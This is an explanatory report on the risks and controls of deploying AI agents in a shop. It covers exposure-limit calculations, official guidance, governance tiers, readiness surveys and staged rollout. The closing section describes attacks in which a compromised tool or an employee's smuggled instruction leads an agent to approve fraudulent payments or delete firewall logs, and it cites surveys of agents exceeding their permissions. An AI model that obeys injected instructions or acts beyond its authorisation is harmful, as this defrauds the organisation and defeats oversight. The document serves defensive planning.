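Finally, 1% is an upper limit, not the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If the shop starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 300 successes give an average estimate of 1/302, or 0.33%. Another common neutral starting point gives 0.17%. Because supposedly neutral assumptions can produce estimates that differ by a factor of two, Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what is already known, such as results from similar systems. For the shop, the upper limit seems right for deciding whether a test has passed, and a best estimate is better for budgeting.

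### Setting an exposure limit

Some faults will get past the tests, so the shop should also work out how much damage agents could do before anyone stops them. If $N$ agents each take $r$ actions a minute, a fault lasts $T$ minutes, and a share $q$ of actions is irreversible, the number of irreversible actions is

$$E = N\,r\,T\,q$$

Three agents that each take four actions a minute take 360 actions in 30 minutes. If 5% of those are irreversible, that is 18 actions. In the worst case, all 18 are wrong, and at 80 euros each the shop could lose 1,440 euros.

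| Change from the original case | Irreversible mistakes, at worst |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Each agent takes one action a minute | 4.5 |
| The shop finds and stops the fault after 5 minutes | 3 |
| A person reviews irreversible actions and catches 80% of the wrong ones | 3.6 |
| Irreversible actions wait 10 minutes before taking effect | 12 |
| The fault lasts 8 hours | 288 |

Slower agents also do less useful work, and approval takes someone's time. Faster detection has neither drawback, provided it doesn't constantly raise false alarms.

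$T$ has to include both the time to notice the fault and the time to stop the agents. If the shop notices after 30 minutes but the agents' certificates stay valid for another hour, and nothing else blocks them, the result is 54 actions instead of 18.

Thirty minutes may be optimistic in any case. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* reports a survey in which organisations took hours or even days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents. Zenity sells security software for agents and paid for the survey, but the shop can instead measure its own response time by planting faults without warning the staff on duty.

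The formula also works backwards. If the shop can bear at most five irreversible mistakes, it has to stop a fault within

$$T = \frac{5}{3 \times 4 \times 0.05} \approx 8.3 \text{ minutes}$$

If the shop can't react that fast, the gateway can stop after five irreversible actions until a person has checked them. This cap works even when nobody has noticed a problem. At the normal rate, though, the agents would reach it about every eight minutes, so the shop might do better to make fewer of their actions irreversible.

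### The Five Eyes guidance and the Gradient Institute's framework

Two official documents from 2026 are directly relevant to deciding whether to deploy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* comes from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The US agency CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid and colleagues, was released on 10 August under the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

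| | Five Eyes guidance | Gradient Institute's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Security of AI agents, alone or in groups | Failures that arise between agents, especially across organisations |
| Suitable tasks | Only low-risk and non-sensitive ones | The organisation weighs possible harm against its controls |
| Identity | Every agent has its own keys or certificates and an entry in a registry | Every instance has an identifier tied to a named owner |
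| Separation | Isolation, mainly to contain attacks and failures | Separate contexts for different principals, and labels that show where shared files came from |
| Recovery | Rollback, tested incident plans, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse | Rollback, cancellation windows, and joint plans between organisations |

The guidance is the stricter of the two. An appendix lists prerequisites such as strong authentication, minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, a sandbox and regular tests of the incident plan. The conclusion recommends that organisations put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks but also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, probably because a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action. It also calls for mechanisms that keep agents from moving into riskier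 work by themselves.

The guidance sets no threshold for low risk, so the shop would struggle to tell whether paying refunds qualifies. It could decide by setting an exposure limit. For example, it might accept 18 mistaken refunds of 80 euros but not 18 deleted customer accounts.

Both documents strongly support identity and recovery as preconditions. They support separate workspaces less strongly, because they cover containing attacks and leaks more than honest agents overwriting each other's work. The case for comparing simultaneous and serial runs is based on database engineering and experiments with agents.

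### When other organisations own some of the agents

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers according to the rules that bind all their agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment whose rules they have all accepted, as in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet unfamiliar agents and have no rules in common with them.

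The shop may be in a different tier than it expects. It controls A and B, but if customers send their own AI assistants to ask for refunds, those assistants become part of the system. Reid and colleagues place customers in the federated tier if they have accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them, and in the open tier otherwise.

The foundational controls depend on the tier. Within one organisation, each agent instance needs its own identifier, each chain of actions needs to be logged, and the systems that already manage staff access need to cover agents too. A federation needs identities that every member can check, a common log that reveals tampering, signed records from each member, and a shared test environment. In the open tier, the shop should assume that any stranger's agent could be hostile.

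| Test | Partners' agents under shared rules | Strangers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an action | The partner has to supply its part of the chain, and the shop can check this with planted requests | The trace ends where the request entered the shop |
| Revoke an agent | The shop can block it at the gateway and time how quickly the partner stops it | The shop can block it, but it may return under another name |
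| Compare with serial runs | Possible in a shared test environment | Only with simulated agents |
| Stop an agent before it records an action | Possible for the shop's own agents, with the partner's test service | Possible for the shop's own agents, with a simulated service |
| Reverse an agent's work | Possible in the shop's own systems, and elsewhere if the partner cooperates | Possible only in the shop's own systems |

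The shop can therefore still run every test on its own side. Simulated agents are a weaker test than real ones because the shop has to guess how other people's agents behave. Reid and colleagues accept simulation mainly where no joint test exists or the other parties aren't known in advance. The shop should include hostile simulated agents, such as an assistant that tries to move the conversation to another messaging service, where the shop's controls don't apply.

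Deals with other companies weaken reversal most, because the shop can't undo them alone once an agent has committed to them. This makes a larger share of actions irreversible. If that share rises from 5% to 20% in the exposure calculation, the count rises from 18 actions to 72. A clearance period, during which either side can cancel, lowers the count. The shop can test this by making a deal with a partner's test system and cancelling it just before the deadline.

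### How ready organisations are

Most organisations would probably fail the tracing test. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all their environments. Just 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access.

In September and October 2025, 285 IT and security professionals answered the survey online. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It had an interest in finding a problem, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a "human sponsor". The Alliance's wording also covers actions traced to systems, so the share that can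 trace them to a responsible person may be lower. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but people who answer online surveys aren't usually a random sample.

Other surveys by the Alliance support the same conclusion. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), based on a survey commissioned by another vendor, Aembit, puts the share at 68%. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports the same result as organisations that can't "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's, which is a milder failing. It adds that 43% use shared or generic service accounts and 31% sometimes run agents under an employee's identity. In Zenity's survey, 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their permissions.

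These are all self-reported answers, and organisations may not know how ready they are. According to TechIntelPro, 68% of respondents to another of the Alliance's surveys were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. That is a good reason to prefer tests to questionnaires, including when the shop assesses a supplier.

Surapani and colleagues would require every consequential action to be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

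### Would this block harmless uses?

Requiring every agent to pass all five tests might keep many useful ones from being deployed. An assistant that drafts replies for Petra can't overpay anyone, and she would learn a lot by using it for a month. Reid and colleagues report that existing approval processes already keep many agent systems from getting beyond experiments, because risk assessors have to approve software whose possible activities nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until its activities can be listed, which rules out some of the most valuable uses.

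The objection is right about the full set of tests, but the shop can introduce them in stages as the possible harm grows:

| Stage | What the agents may do | What the shop needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies and suggest refunds, which an employee carries out | A name for each instance and a log |
| 2 | Change records that the shop can restore exactly | Passes in both identity tests, the shared-state test and the reversal test |
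| 3 | Pay refunds of up to 20 euros, with a cap on the number per hour | Passes in all five tests and an exposure limit |
| 4 | Pay larger refunds, with approval above a set amount | Measured error rates and detection times from stage 3 |

At stage 1 the agents take no irreversible actions, so the exposure is zero however slowly the shop notices a fault. The drafts also show how often the agents are wrong and how quickly they work, which the shop needs for its later calculations.

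ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend that organisations expand agents' access and independence in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. Many organisations already do something similar. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, while 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

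The tests may even make approval easier. An assessor can check that the shop can identify a refund agent, stop it and reverse most of its work, although they can't list everything the agent might do.

Even with staging, a small business may not have anyone who can build a test copy of its systems. It may sensibly stay at stage 1 or rely on a supplier that can show its own test results. Success at one stage is also only limited evidence that the next will succeed. Petra's corrections may be preventing errors that would spread once she stops reading every draft, so the shop should treat stage 3 as a new set of conditions and begin it with few agents and low limits.

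### A well-identified agent can still do harm

The other objection is that an agent can pass every test and still behave badly. For example, an agent that has its own certificate, avoids conflicts with other agents and recovers perfectly from crashes can still send money to a thief.

In one example from ASD's ACSC, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions carry the trusted agent's identity, the audit log looks normal, which delays detection. In another example, an employee asks an agent that installs security updates to delete the firewall logs, slipping the request into an ordinary instruction. The employee has no authority to request this, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions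 allow it.

The three preconditions determine how soon the company can identify the agent that paid the attacker, whether it can stop that agent without shutting down the others, and how much of the damage it can reverse. They are not meant to make an agent choose well, and identity could make matters worse here if staff take a valid name in the log as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues argue more broadly for using several imperfect safeguards, since one may stop a failure that another misses. They also acknowledge large gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

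Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same bad actions get past all three. A forged instruction in a customer's email can pass the identity, version and repeat-payment checks, so the shop still needs a limit on the action itself, such as allowing refunds only to the original card.

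The shop therefore has to test behaviour separately, for instance by sending its agents hostile emails and tampering with their tools. This testing also requires the preconditions, because without a reliable trace the shop couldn't tell which message misled which agent. An agent that passes all five tests but still follows instructions in customers' emails should stay at stage 1.
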